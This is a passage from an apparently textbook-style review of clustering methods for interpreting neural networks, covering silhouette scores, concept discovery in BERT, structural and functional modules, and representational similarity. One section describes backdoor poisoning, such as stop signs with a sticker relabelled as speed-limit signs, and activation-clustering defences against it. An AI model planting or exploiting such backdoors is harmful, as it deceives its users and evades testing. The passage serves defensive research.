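The score is close to 1 for an input deep inside a compact group far from the others, about 0 for an input on the boundary between two groups, and negative for an input closer to another group than to its own. The input with activation 2 has a = 1 and b = 7.5, so its score is 0.87. The average over all four inputs is also 0.87.

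### Finding poisoned training examples

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used k-means to detect backdoors, which are hidden rules that change a network's output whenever a chosen trigger appears. Someone who can add examples to the network's training data can plant one. In one of their tests, the added examples were pictures of stop signs with a yellow note stuck on them, labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained network recognised ordinary signs correctly, so normal testing would not reveal the backdoor.

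The method relies on the idea that a real speed-limit sign and a poisoned stop sign get the same label for different reasons. The network recognises the first by its own features and the second by the features of a stop sign plus the note, and this difference should be visible in the activations. The method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run the training examples through it and record the last hidden layer.
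3. Separate the activation vectors by class, and reduce those of each class to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are as independent of one another as possible.
4. Split each class in two with k-means.
5. Decide whether either half is poisoned.

Chen and colleagues tested the first four steps on handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned. The steps separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy. Applying them to the raw pixels gave 58.6%, which is worse than the 90% from calling every example clean. The F1 score is more informative because it is high only if most flagged examples are poisoned and most poisoned examples are flagged. It was 99.96% for the activations and 15.8% for the pixels. With 33% of the data poisoned, the F1 score for the pixels rose to 86%, so using activations instead of pixels helped much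 less. On road signs and film reviews, the activations separated the poisoned examples perfectly.

The team tested whether k-means would split a varied class into its natural subgroups instead of separating out the poisoned inputs. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. K-means still separated the poisoned digits from the legitimate ones with 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that this is because the network had to learn to tell a 4 from the merged class but never had to tell a 7 from an 8, so the activations for 7s and 8s stayed much closer together.

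The fifth step is necessary because k-means also splits clean classes in two. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to judge the result. The first is relative size, since poisoned examples should form a small group while a clean class should split more evenly. The second is the silhouette score. The third, reclassification, trains a new network without one of the groups and then uses it to classify the examples in that group. The group's score is the number of examples given their original label divided by the number given the most common other label. A group that scores below 1 is considered poisoned.

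| Class | Smaller group: poisoned / clean | Silhouette: poisoned / clean | Reclassification score: poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0 / 8.92 |
| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
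| Negative film reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

The first two measures, size and silhouette, fail on some classes. The poisoned warning signs split 29 to 71, almost exactly like the clean digit 4, and their silhouette is the same as when the class is clean. Chen and colleagues recommend a silhouette threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, which would miss them. Reclassification was correct in every case, but it requires training another network. It works better because it uses new evidence about the examples, while size and silhouette only describe the shape of the split.

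A person can also inspect the groups. The smaller group of negative film reviews contained 479 texts, and an automatic summary of its topics listed "good", "fun" and the attackers' made-up signature. Once the poisoned examples are known, the defender can correct their labels and continue training. This removed most of the backdoor's effect on the digit network in 14 passes over the corrected examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the full data.

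Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, point out that judging clusters by size works only if the poisoned examples are a minority of their class. Some kinds of poisoning also leave no clear separation in the activations, so an even split doesn't prove that a dataset is clean.

### Looking for concepts

In the poisoning problem, the researcher knows what the two groups should be. A more ambitious use of clustering is to discover categories nobody has specified. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered BERT's activation vectors for about 210,000 words in news sentences, leaving out function words and very frequent words. Their algorithm built a tree by repeatedly merging the two groups whose union increased J the least, and they cut the tree into 1,000 groups per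 layer.

Three annotators looked at 279 groups from the last layer and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. Many groups were finer than the categories linguists use. For instance, decimal numbers used as percentages and those used for sums of money formed separate, neighbouring groups. Other groups reflected associations in the training text. For example, the word "housekeeping", in a sentence about welfare staff that didn't mention anyone's sex, was grouped with "Moms", "Granny" and "Maid".

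Only 30% of the 1,000 groups matched a part of speech, where a match required at least 90% of a group's words to have the same tag. With nine broad parts of speech instead of the detailed set, the figure rose to 50%. A probe for parts of speech would have found those categories easily, but it would not have led researchers to look for percentages and sums of money.

The 87% figure is well above chance, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found a pattern in only 14% of random sets of sentences. But a group counted as "meaningful" if its members had any linguistic relation, including a shared prefix or a capital letter. Meaningful groups also don't require much computation by the network. Groups made from BERT's initial word vectors, before it has used any context, matched WordNet's dictionary categories better than groups from its last layer did.

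In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) grouped images by the activations they produced in a layer of a network. They used HDBSCAN instead of k-means, which needs the number of groups in advance, because nobody knows how many concepts a layer has. HDBSCAN looks for regions where vectors are densely packed, sets the number of groups itself and can leave isolated inputs ungrouped. In a late layer of a 50-layer classifier, one group consisted of pictures of people holding fish. Most training pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show a person holding one, so the network may have learned to recognise the pose as much as the fish.

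More recent work applies clustering to larger models and other kinds of text. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) used k-means to split the activations of models trained on computer code into 350 groups, then had a language model label each group. One group held the names of mathematical functions, such as "abs", "floor" and "pow". *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses groups like those of Dalvi and colleagues to explain single predictions. For a token that strongly influenced the output, it reports which group the token's vector belongs to. This can distinguish between different uses of the word "trump", for example.

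The tree method does not scale to large datasets because it compares every vector with every other. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, tested it on a 3-billion-parameter model. It used 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors and failed on larger sets. K-means handled 500,000 vectors in about seven minutes with 17.5 gigabytes. Their own method took about nine minutes but used only 2.5 gigabytes. It learns a fixed-size list of vectors, called the codebook, and replaces each activation vector with the nearest entry. Training adjusts the entries so that the original vector can be reconstructed from its replacement as closely as possible. Inputs that share an entry form a group.

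All these methods put each vector in exactly one group. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) argues that a language model's activation vector is approximately a sum of contributions from many concepts, such as tense, number, sentiment and topic. If so, a single set of groups describes the vectors poorly. Ten independent yes-or-no properties produce 1,024 combinations, and an algorithm that makes fewer groups has to merge some of them. It will usually separate inputs by the properties that change the activations most.

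In the earlier example, two units have activations s + g and s, where s is sentence length and g is grammatical number. K-means with two groups would separate long sentences from short ones and miss grammatical number, although a linear probe can recover it perfectly. The absence of a group matching a property is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks that information.

### Groups in data that has none

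K-means always returns k groups, whatever the data. Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, so that there are no clusters at all. With k = 2, the algorithm cuts the line in the middle. An input at position x in the left half has

a = x² + (½ − x)²

b = ¾ − x

At x = ¼, for instance, a is 0.125 and b is 0.5, so the silhouette is 0.75. The average over the whole line is about 0.63, nearly twice the highest score in the table above for any poisoned class, where the groups were real.

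The scores differ so much because of the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, splitting the inputs along one leaves their spread along the other nine unchanged, so inputs on the same side remain almost as far apart as inputs on opposite sides. If the ten dimensions are independent and follow the same bell curve, splitting the data through its centre gives a silhouette score of only about 0.06. Chen and colleagues' clean classes scored not much higher, between 0.07 and 0.11. Researchers therefore need to compare a silhouette score with that of unclustered data that has the same number of dimensions and a similar spread.

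A significance test between the groups does not solve the problem. If a researcher cuts a single bell curve at its middle, the averages of the two halves differ by 1.6 standard deviations, which is highly significant in any ordinary test on a hundred inputs. Such a test is valid only if the groups were fixed before anyone looked at the data, but the algorithm chose them to be as different as possible.

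Choosing the number of groups, k, is also difficult because J always falls as k rises, reaching zero when every input has its own group. Researchers often plot J against k and look for an "elbow" where J stops falling quickly. The evenly filled line has no elbow because J falls smoothly in proportion to 1/k². Sharma and colleagues found no clear elbow in their models, and Dalvi and colleagues found both the elbow and the silhouette unreliable. Dalvi's team chose 1,000 groups because that number avoided too many very large or very small ones. This is a sensible way to get readable groups, but it isn't evidence that BERT has 1,000 concepts.

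Other choices change what the groups contain:

- **Layer.** In BERT, groups of words that share a string of letters were most common in the initial word vectors and became rarer with depth, while groups matching parts of speech were mostly in the middle and upper layers.
- **Summary of each unit.** An image network's channel has an activation at every position, which Bäuerle and colleagues reduced to one or two numbers. With the maximum, pictures on a white background shared a group with pictures that merely had bright areas. With the average, they formed three separate groups.
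- **Dataset.** In a small image classifier, a group of night scenes appeared when Bäuerle and colleagues used the training pictures but not when they used the test pictures. Larger samples usually gave more and finer groups.
- **Further training.** In one of the code models, 33% of the groups consisted mainly of tokens with a shared prefix. After Sharma and colleagues trained it further to identify programming languages, the figure was 12%.

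Some of these differences are informative, because BERT's layers contain different information and further training changes a model. But a statement such as "the network has a concept of night scenes" is incomplete without the layer, data and settings that produced the group.

Stability tests repeat the clustering with different starting guesses or different samples of inputs. To compare two results, a researcher can count the pairs of inputs that both results group together or both separate, then correct for the number expected by chance. Sharma and colleagues instead edited programs without changing the programs' behavior, and report that the groups changed little. Unstable groups suggest that the boundaries are arbitrary, but groups can be stable without being real. For example, if points are spread evenly along a line, k-means with two clusters will split them near the middle every time.

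Null data can catch this error. The researcher generates vectors with the same overall spread as the real ones but no clusters, runs the same algorithm on them and compares the results. The gap statistic is a formal version:

gap(k) = (average log J on null data) − (log J on real data)

A large gap means the real vectors fit into k groups much more tightly than the unclustered null data does. Chen and colleagues tried to use the gap to distinguish clean classes from poisoned ones, but report that this was "largely unsuccessful". A clean class can have natural subgroups, which the null data lacks, so a large gap doesn't mean that one of the groups is poisoned.

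The choice of null model depends on the claim. Comparing the activations with vectors that have no clusters tests whether the activations form groups at all. Clustering the raw inputs, as Chen and colleagues did with pixels and Chater and Conkey did with word frequencies, tests whether the network created the groups. Comparison with an untrained network can test whether the groups depend on training. NETtalk's division between vowels and consonants would probably pass the first test, but that would not show how much of the division came from the output code.

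### From a group to what the network uses

Even real groups may have no role in the network's computation. In the road camera, the activations of units A, B and C are (1, 0, 1) for a dog, (1, 1, 0) for a car and (0, 0, 0) for an empty road. These three points are equally far apart, so if each kind of picture is equally common, k-means with k = 2 has three equally good solutions. If unit C's activation for a dog were 10 instead of 1, k-means would reliably separate dogs from everything else, even though the camera does not use C.

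Testing whether a network uses a group's category requires an intervention. Yu and colleagues took the vector from which the model makes its prediction, found its group, and removed the direction of the group's average vector, using the same kind of subtraction as amnesic probing. They then measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction changed. On film reviews, it changed by 0.48 to 0.50 in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that had been trained further for the task, and by 0.02 to 0.06 in Llama-2. The codebook method caused the largest change in most settings, but the differences between methods were usually much smaller than those between models.

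A large change in output after removing a group's average direction does not show that the model uses the category. The group's average vector includes whatever all the groups have in common, unless the researcher first subtracts the overall average. If an activation vector equals its group's average, removing that direction leaves only zeros, which would change the output of almost any network. Removing the difference between two groups' averages would be a more specific test, and removing random directions of similar size would show how much damage to expect from any such change. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) also removes groups by projection, on the grounds that this is more targeted than subtracting the whole average vector, but both methods can also remove what the groups share.

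There is one kind of grouping whose connection to the computation is exact. Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, put two inputs in the same group if they activate the same set of ReLU units. Within such a group, every active unit passes its sum on unchanged and every other unit outputs zero. All the layers together therefore reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

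f(x) = Ωx + c

The weights in Ω are the same for every input in the group, so within that group they determine how each input feature affects the result before the final nonlinear function is applied.

One test of this method used a small network with ten yes-or-no inputs, of which only three mattered. The right answer was the first input if the third was "yes", and the second input otherwise. Inputs to the trained network fell into three groups. One contained the cases where the answer was "no", and the other two corresponded to the two halves of the rule. In the group where the third input was "yes", the weight on the second input was zero, which is correct because the rule ignores the second input in those cases.

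This network was trained with a penalty on activity. Without the penalty, it still solved the problem but had eight groups, one for each combination of the three relevant inputs. Exact groups can therefore differ between networks that give the same answers, and they don't necessarily match the categories a person would use to describe the task. Picchiotti and Gori also warn that the number of groups can become very large, which would make them hard to interpret even though the formula for each is exact.

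## Grouping units into modules

Clustering algorithms can group units as well as inputs. Each unit has a profile, such as its weights to other units or its activations on thousands of inputs, and the algorithm groups units with similar profiles. If a network with thousands of units divided into a few dozen groups with different functions, researchers could study it one group at a time.

### Structural and functional modules

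Modules can be defined by structure or by function. A structural module is a group of units with strong weights among themselves and weak weights to the rest of the network. A functional module is a group of units that are active together or that work on the same tasks. Neuroscientists make a similar distinction. Structural brain networks consist of regions connected by nerve fibres, while functional ones consist of regions whose fMRI signals rise and fall together, during a task or at rest.

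Structural and functional modules need not coincide. Two unconnected units will be active together if they receive the same input. In a network where information passes only from one layer to the next, units in the same layer have no direct connections, so a structural method can group them only through their shared connections to units in neighbouring layers. Using different inputs or tasks can also change the functional modules, but not the structural ones, which depend only on the weights.

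In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi note that theorists have attributed the specialisation of brain regions to limits on connectivity and to the physical geometry of the cortex. Ordinary artificial networks are not penalised for long connections, so any modules they develop must have another cause.

### Cutting a network along its weak connections

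To look for structural modules, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Each unit is a point, and the strength of the link between two units is the size of their weight, ignoring its sign. They scored a division into groups X₁ to X_k by its normalized cut:

n-cut = sum over groups of W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group i. vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of each unit's links, summed over all the units in the group.

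Suppose units P and Q feed into units R and S. The weights are 3 from P to R, 3 from Q to S, 1 from P to S and −1 from Q to R. The absolute values of the weights on each unit's links add up to 4.

| Division | Strength of links cut | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {P, R} and {Q, S} | 2 | 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.50 |
| {P} and {Q, R, S} | 4 | 4/4 + 4/12 = 1.33 |
| {P, S} and {Q, R} | 6 | 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.50 |
| {P, Q} and {R, S} | 8 | 8/8 + 8/8 = 2.00 |

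The first division is the best. Dividing by the group's volume stops the method from splitting off weakly connected units. Cutting off a unit whose only link has strength 0.1 severs little link strength, but that link is the unit's entire volume, so the unit adds 1 to the n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link strength that leaves the group, which is 25% for the best division here.

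A large network has far too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds a good one approximately:

1. Put the link strengths in a matrix A and each unit's total on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Calculate the first k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A). Each is a list with one number per unit, in which strongly linked units tend to have similar numbers.
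3. Use each unit's k numbers as its coordinates, and group the units with k-means.

In the small network, with the units in the order P, Q, R, S, the first list is (1, 1, 1, 1), which does not separate the units. The second is (1, −1, 1, −1), so k-means groups P with R and Q with S.

### Which trained networks are clusterable

Spectral clustering returns groups for any network, and uneven weights alone can lower the n-cut. Filan and colleagues therefore compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same design. They also compared them with versions made by shuffling the weights within each layer 50 times, which keeps the same weights but destroys their arrangement. They divided each network into 12 groups and trained most kinds of network five times, often pruning them by setting 90% of the weights to zero.

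| Network and training | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Runs below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, with dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, with a penalty on total weight size and pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
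| Larger convolutional (VGG), CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| The same, with dropout and pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Untrained versions of the fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so most training made them more clusterable. The comparison with shuffled weights is harder to pass, and several kinds of network failed it. Filan and colleagues also tested six pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Five had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles, and the sixth had a lower n-cut than 99. Some differences were small, however. For example, a 50-layer network scored 4.13, compared with 4.19 for its shuffles.

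A network can be more clusterable than chance and still be far from having separate parts. In the pruned digit networks with dropout, on average about 70% of a group's link strength went to units outside the group, compared with 77% after shuffling.

The structure seems to come from learning rather than from the training procedure alone. Networks that were trained on random images with random labels, but never learned them, were no more clusterable than untrained networks before pruning, and no more clusterable than their own shuffles after pruning. With the number of random images cut to 3,000 and longer training, all ten networks without dropout memorised the labels and had a lower n-cut than their shuffles.

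Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network can work independently. They put two narrow digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, a task that lets a network process each half separately. Before pruning, all five networks were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, compared with two of five when both halves always showed the same digit. In a different test, networks that learned to classify both digits and pictures of vertical lines had an n-cut between those of networks trained on either kind alone. This didn't fit the idea, because the n-cut should have been lower than both if parts of the network specialised in different kinds of picture.

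A network can also be much more modular without performing better or worse. Filan and colleagues strengthened the starting weights within ten random groups of units and weakened those between groups. After training and pruning, the digit networks had an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, with nearly the same accuracy.

### Units that work on the same tasks

In 2019 a team of neuroscientists looked for functional modules in recurrent networks, which feed their activations back in as input at the next time step. Each network had 256 recurrent units and learned 20 tasks, most of them common in animal experiments. Depending on the task, the network had to respond towards a stimulus or away from it, wait before responding, choose the stronger of two stimuli, or judge whether two stimuli matched. An extra input indicated the current task.

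The team measured each unit's involvement in a task by its task variance:

TV = average over time of the variance of the unit's activation across the task's stimuli

A unit that stays at 5 whatever the stimulus has a task variance of 0, while one that is at 0 for half the stimuli and 2 for the other half has a task variance of 1. The team divided each unit's 20 task variances by the largest so that strong and weak units were comparable. They then grouped the resulting profiles with k-means, using the silhouette score to choose the number of groups.

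The network they examined most closely had about 15 clusters. Ablating one cluster mainly harmed the tasks that required responding away from the stimulus. Two others mattered for choosing between stimuli, one for each input channel. The clusters served processes that several tasks shared, so they did not correspond one-to-one with tasks.

Whether such clusters appeared depended heavily on the units' activation function. Across 256 combinations of settings, networks that learned the tasks had between 2 and 30 clusters, the minimum and maximum the team allowed. More than 80% of networks with ReLU or a smooth version of it had more than five clusters. About 80% of networks with functions that level off at high values had two, but since two was the minimum, they may have had no real clusters.

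When networks learned tasks one after another, with a method that protects earlier learning, more units took part equally in two related decision tasks. Recordings from monkeys doing similar tasks showed the same mixing.

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* measured variance separately for each period of a task, such as the stimulus or the delay, and grouped units hierarchically. Modular organization in its networks, which learned 15 tasks, did not depend on the activation function. The disagreement may come partly from the finer measure, since two units can be active in the same tasks but during different periods.

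*Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) described each unit by its correlation with every input and every output. In a digit network with 14 × 14 pixels and ten outputs, each unit's profile had 206 numbers. Watanabe treated two units as having the same role if their profiles were identical except for opposite signs, then grouped the units into a tree using the same merging rule that Dalvi and colleagues used for BERT's word vectors. One of the four largest groups responded to ink in the shape of a 0 and correlated most strongly with the output "0".

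These profiles are easy to read, but a unit can correlate with an output it doesn't affect, as the road camera's unit C does. Watanabe also acknowledges that there is no way to tell which clustering criterion gives the best description of a network.

### Functional networks in language models

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied independent component analysis, a standard method for finding functional networks in fMRI data, to language models. The method, which Chen and colleagues used to shorten activation vectors, treats each recorded signal as a weighted sum of a few independent sources. A functional network is the set of units with large weights on one source. The units are the coordinates of what each MLP block adds to the residual stream (9,216 in GPT-2), not the neurons inside the block.

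To test whether the same networks recur, Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from 100 texts combined, then compared them with networks extracted from other texts individually. They counted a match when the intersection over union exceeded 0.2, which for networks of equal size means sharing more than a third of their units. GPT-2 produced many matches. ChatGLM3, with about 6 billion parameters, produced only 19 across four kinds of text. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few. They may be right, but the count is weak evidence for stable networks in that model.

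They then masked the networks in versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on each test. The ten networks together contain less than 2% of the units.

| Test | Intact | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news article | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Sentiment of a film review | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 87.6% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| Questions about a passage (F1 score) | 34.0% | 31.5% | 13.4% |

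Masking one network of 15 units lowered accuracy on news topics to 67.5%, while masking another of the same size left it at 84.8%, so some of these units are clearly important to the model. But the experiment doesn't establish that the networks have different functions, because Liu and colleagues report single-network results for only one task.

The results for larger models suggest general damage. In Qwen2.5-3B, masking the ten networks reduced accuracy on film reviews from 84.4% to zero. A model that had lost only the ability to detect sentiment could still guess correctly about half the time, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports a small set of neurons that stay highly active across different tasks, and a method based on co-activation could easily select such neurons. The random control does little to rule this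 out, because a random 15% of the units excludes any given unit 85% of the time. A better control would mask units with equally large activations that belong to none of the networks.

Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only the units in the functional networks. With 830 of the 9,216 units left, GPT-2 still classified 84.6% of the news articles correctly. This is evidence that a small set of MLP outputs is enough for the task when attention is intact. Without a random set of 830 units for comparison, it is unclear how much the result depends on which units are kept.

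### Whether structural clusters do distinct jobs

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, split each cluster by layer and compared every piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They tested whether the pieces were more "important" and more "coherent" than the random groups. A group is important if ablating it lowers accuracy, and coherent if its units respond to related things. They measured coherence in several ways, including how much the accuracy loss from ablation varied between classes and how strongly a single artificial image could activate the whole group.

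They used two summaries to compare the clusters with random groups. The Fisher statistic is based on each cluster's rank among the random groups and averages 0.98 if the clusters are no different from them. The effect measure compares average sizes, with 1 meaning no difference. The table gives both for clusters made from the weights of the whole network.

| Network | Accuracy lost: Fisher / effect | Variation between classes: Fisher / effect | Response to one image: Fisher / effect |
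|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 / 1.12 | 0.91 / 0.70 | 1.32 / 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 2.12 / 0.41 | 1.46 / 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 0.49 / 0.79 | 1.72 / 1.04 |

For the CIFAR-10 network, the Fisher statistic for accuracy is high even though the average cluster mattered less than a random group. This can happen because the statistic gives most weight to the top ranks. For example, the statistic would be about 1.49 if four clusters in ten were more important than all 19 random groups and the other six were less important than all of them. So the method finds some unusually important groups, but a typical cluster is not necessarily one of them.

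Clusters were rarely more specific to a class than random groups, but they tended to respond more strongly to a single image. Hod and colleagues conclude that clusters perform coherent sub-tasks that are not tied to one class. The image test is partly circular for clusters made from correlated activations, because units that are active together should be easy to activate with one image. The weight-based clusters provide a more independent test, and in the ImageNet networks they also responded more strongly than random groups, by a modest margin.

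Hod and colleagues present the method as a way to decide which groups deserve closer study. It does not identify what a group does.

### Modules for kinds of reasoning

Starting with tasks and finding the neurons that each one needs gives stronger evidence of specialisation. Han, Andreas and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026). The tasks covered four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

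Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every MLP neuron, Han and colleagues estimated how much it contributed to the difference:

estimated effect = change in activation × effect of a small change in activation on the answer's score

If a neuron's activation rises from 2 to 5, and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the score, its estimated effect on the score is 0.3. The researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The average overlap between two tasks' neurons (intersection over union) was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with the values those neurons had on the altered problem, and tested the model on the other tasks.

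| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This amounts to a double dissociation between every pair of domains, and the pattern held in all six models. Earlier localizers for reasoning mostly did not identify units with such specific effects. Han and colleagues may have succeeded because they chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by a difference in activation.

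The modules are loose, however. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their top neurons, and some of that sharing comes from near-duplicate tasks, such as arithmetic problems in different formats.

Tasks in a domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to the subject matter rather than do the reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which can represent the words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, they found only the division between language and everything else. GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of ability and size, but additional controls for similarity of meaning supported the same conclusion.

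### The analyst's choices

The number of groups can determine whether a network appears modular. Filan and colleagues repeated their test using different numbers of groups on 40 pruned networks, with 320 shuffles of each. With four, seven or ten groups, 37 to 40 of the networks beat all their shuffles, but with two groups none did.

Checking whether the modules are interpretable doesn't settle how many there should be either. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of a 3-billion-parameter model into 10 and then 20 modules, and all of them had interpretable functions both times. With 20, a large programming module became several smaller ones, including one for analysing and debugging code. Brain researchers face the same choice. *Quantitative models reveal the organization of diverse cognitive functions in the brain* grouped over 100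 tasks by the fMRI activity they produced, and chose six clusters by looking at the clustering tree. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applied task-variance clustering to networks trained on five tasks. The best number of clusters varied slightly between networks, but every network had a cluster that was active in all tasks and others that specialised in one or two.

The choice of similarity measure also matters. Suppose one feature is active in 900 of 1,000 passages and another is active in only 10 of those 900. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared passages by the smaller total, which gives 10/10 = 1, the highest possible similarity. Intersection over union gives 10/900, or 0.01. The phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, gives 0.03.

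In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) compared five such measures on about 16,000 sparse-autoencoder features from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2b. They counted how often features were active in the same 256-token passage, then used spectral clustering to group the features into "lobes", named after the lobes of the brain. All five measures produced a lobe for mathematics and code. With three lobes, clustering by the phi coefficient also separated short messages and dialogue from scientific papers.

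Li and colleagues then asked whether features in the same lobe also have similar directions in activation space. The match was closest with the phi coefficient, where it exceeded the result for randomly permuted labels by 954 standard deviations. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction beat one using random directions by 74 standard deviations. These results rule out chance, but they don't show how strong the relationship is. The null models are also easy to beat, because they contain no relationship between meaning and direction. Li and colleagues did not ablate the lobes, so a "mathematics and code lobe" is a set of features that are active in the same documents, and nothing yet shows that it works as a unit.

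Filan and colleagues also used a stricter null model, shuffling only the weights that survived pruning, which preserves the pattern of connections. These shuffled networks were more clusterable than those from the ordinary shuffle, so part of the original effect came from which connections remained. The trained networks were still more clusterable than either, so the strengths of those connections mattered too.

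A partition therefore shows that a particular kind of grouping describes the units better than a particular null model does. To show that a group is a working part of the network, researchers have to test it on inputs that were not used to find it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), from Goodfire and Imperial College London, tests groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. On new prompts, it removes a group to see whether the prediction fails, then keeps the group and ablates the other MLP neurons in the tested layers to see whether the prediction survives. With groups limited to 128 neurons across all layers, a group could explain the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of the prompts. This shows that reusable groups of neurons exist, but the method found no group that small for the remaining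 prompts.

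## Comparing the geometry of whole representations

Comparing two networks, or a network and a brain, is hard because their units rarely correspond. Even the three NETtalk networks, which shared a design, had no matching units. A comparison with a brain may involve voxels on one side and MLP neurons on the other. The review *Representational geometry* notes that finding a mapping between such different units is difficult and generally requires a separate experiment.

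Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring how differently each system responds to pairs of stimuli, then comparing those differences across systems. Two systems with different units may each respond similarly to a dog and a cat, but very differently to a dog and a bus. The distances between a system's responses make up its representational geometry. In 2008, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini turned this idea into a standard method, representational similarity analysis (RSA).

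### Correlating two sets of distances

RSA has three steps:

1. Present the same stimuli to both systems and record an activity vector for each stimulus.
2. Within each system, calculate the distance between every pair of vectors. The result is that system's distance matrix.
3. Correlate the two matrices, using each pair of stimuli once.

Suppose layer A has two units, layer B has one, and four pictures produce these activations:

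| Picture | Layer A, unit 1 | Layer A, unit 2 | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Car | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Bus | 3 | 4 | 8 |

A distance matrix is symmetric, so one table can hold the distances for both layers. Straight-line distances in layer A are above the diagonal, and those in layer B are below it.

| | Dog | Cat | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
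| **Cat** | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| **Car** | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| **Bus** | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The correlation between the six distances in A (3, 4, 5, 5, 4, 3) and the six in B (1, 5, 7, 4, 6, 2) is 0.77. Calculating it does not require deciding which unit of A corresponds to the unit of B.

RSA therefore allows comparisons that would otherwise be impossible. *Representational maps in the brain* describes how Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared human fMRI patterns with single-cell recordings from monkeys viewing pictures of animate and inanimate objects. Both datasets came from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway.

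A high correlation is evidence only that the distances are similar. *How can deep learning advance computational modeling of sensory information processing?* (2018) points out that infinitely many representations share any given distance matrix. For example, rotating layer A by 45 degrees would change what each unit responds to but leave every distance the same.

### Kernel alignment and regression

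Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a related measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

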